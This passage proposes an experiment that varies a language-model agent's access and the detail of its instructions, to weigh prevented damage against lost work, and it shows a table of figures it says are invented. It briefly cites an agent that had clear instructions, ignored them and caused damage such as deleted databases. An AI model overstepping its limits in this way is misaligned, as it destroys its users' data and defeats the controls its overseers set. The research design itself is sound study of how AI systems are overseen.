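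An experiment could separate the effects of narrower limits from those of better judgment by varying a language-model agent's permissions and instructions independently on the same ordinary tasks, then measuring both the harm and the useful work. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. Security researchers have compared withholding tools from an agent with adding warnings to its prompt, but they were testing defences against hostile text the agent reads. An agent that resists such text can still make bad choices of its own.

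A suitable experiment would need four groups, combining wide or narrow access with brief or detailed instructions. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Access and instructions | Tasks with serious damage, per 1,000 | Tasks completed, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wide access, brief instructions | 20 | 900 |
| Wide access, detailed instructions | 8 | 890 |
| Narrow access, brief instructions | 2 | 850 |
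| Narrow access, detailed instructions | 2 | 850 |

With these results, detailed instructions would prevent 12 incidents but reduce completed tasks by ten, which is worthwhile by most standards. Narrowing access as well would prevent six more incidents but reduce completed tasks by another 40, or nearly seven for each additional incident prevented. That would be worthwhile to prevent deleted databases but not badly formatted reports. The instructions would add nothing once access was narrow, which nobody could learn by testing each remedy alone.

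Instructions are only part of judgment. Lemkin's agent, for example, had clear instructions and didn't follow them. Researchers would therefore also need to repeat the four conditions with different models. If a later model with wide access did as little damage as an earlier one with narrow access, and completed more tasks, the results would be a reason to widen its permissions.
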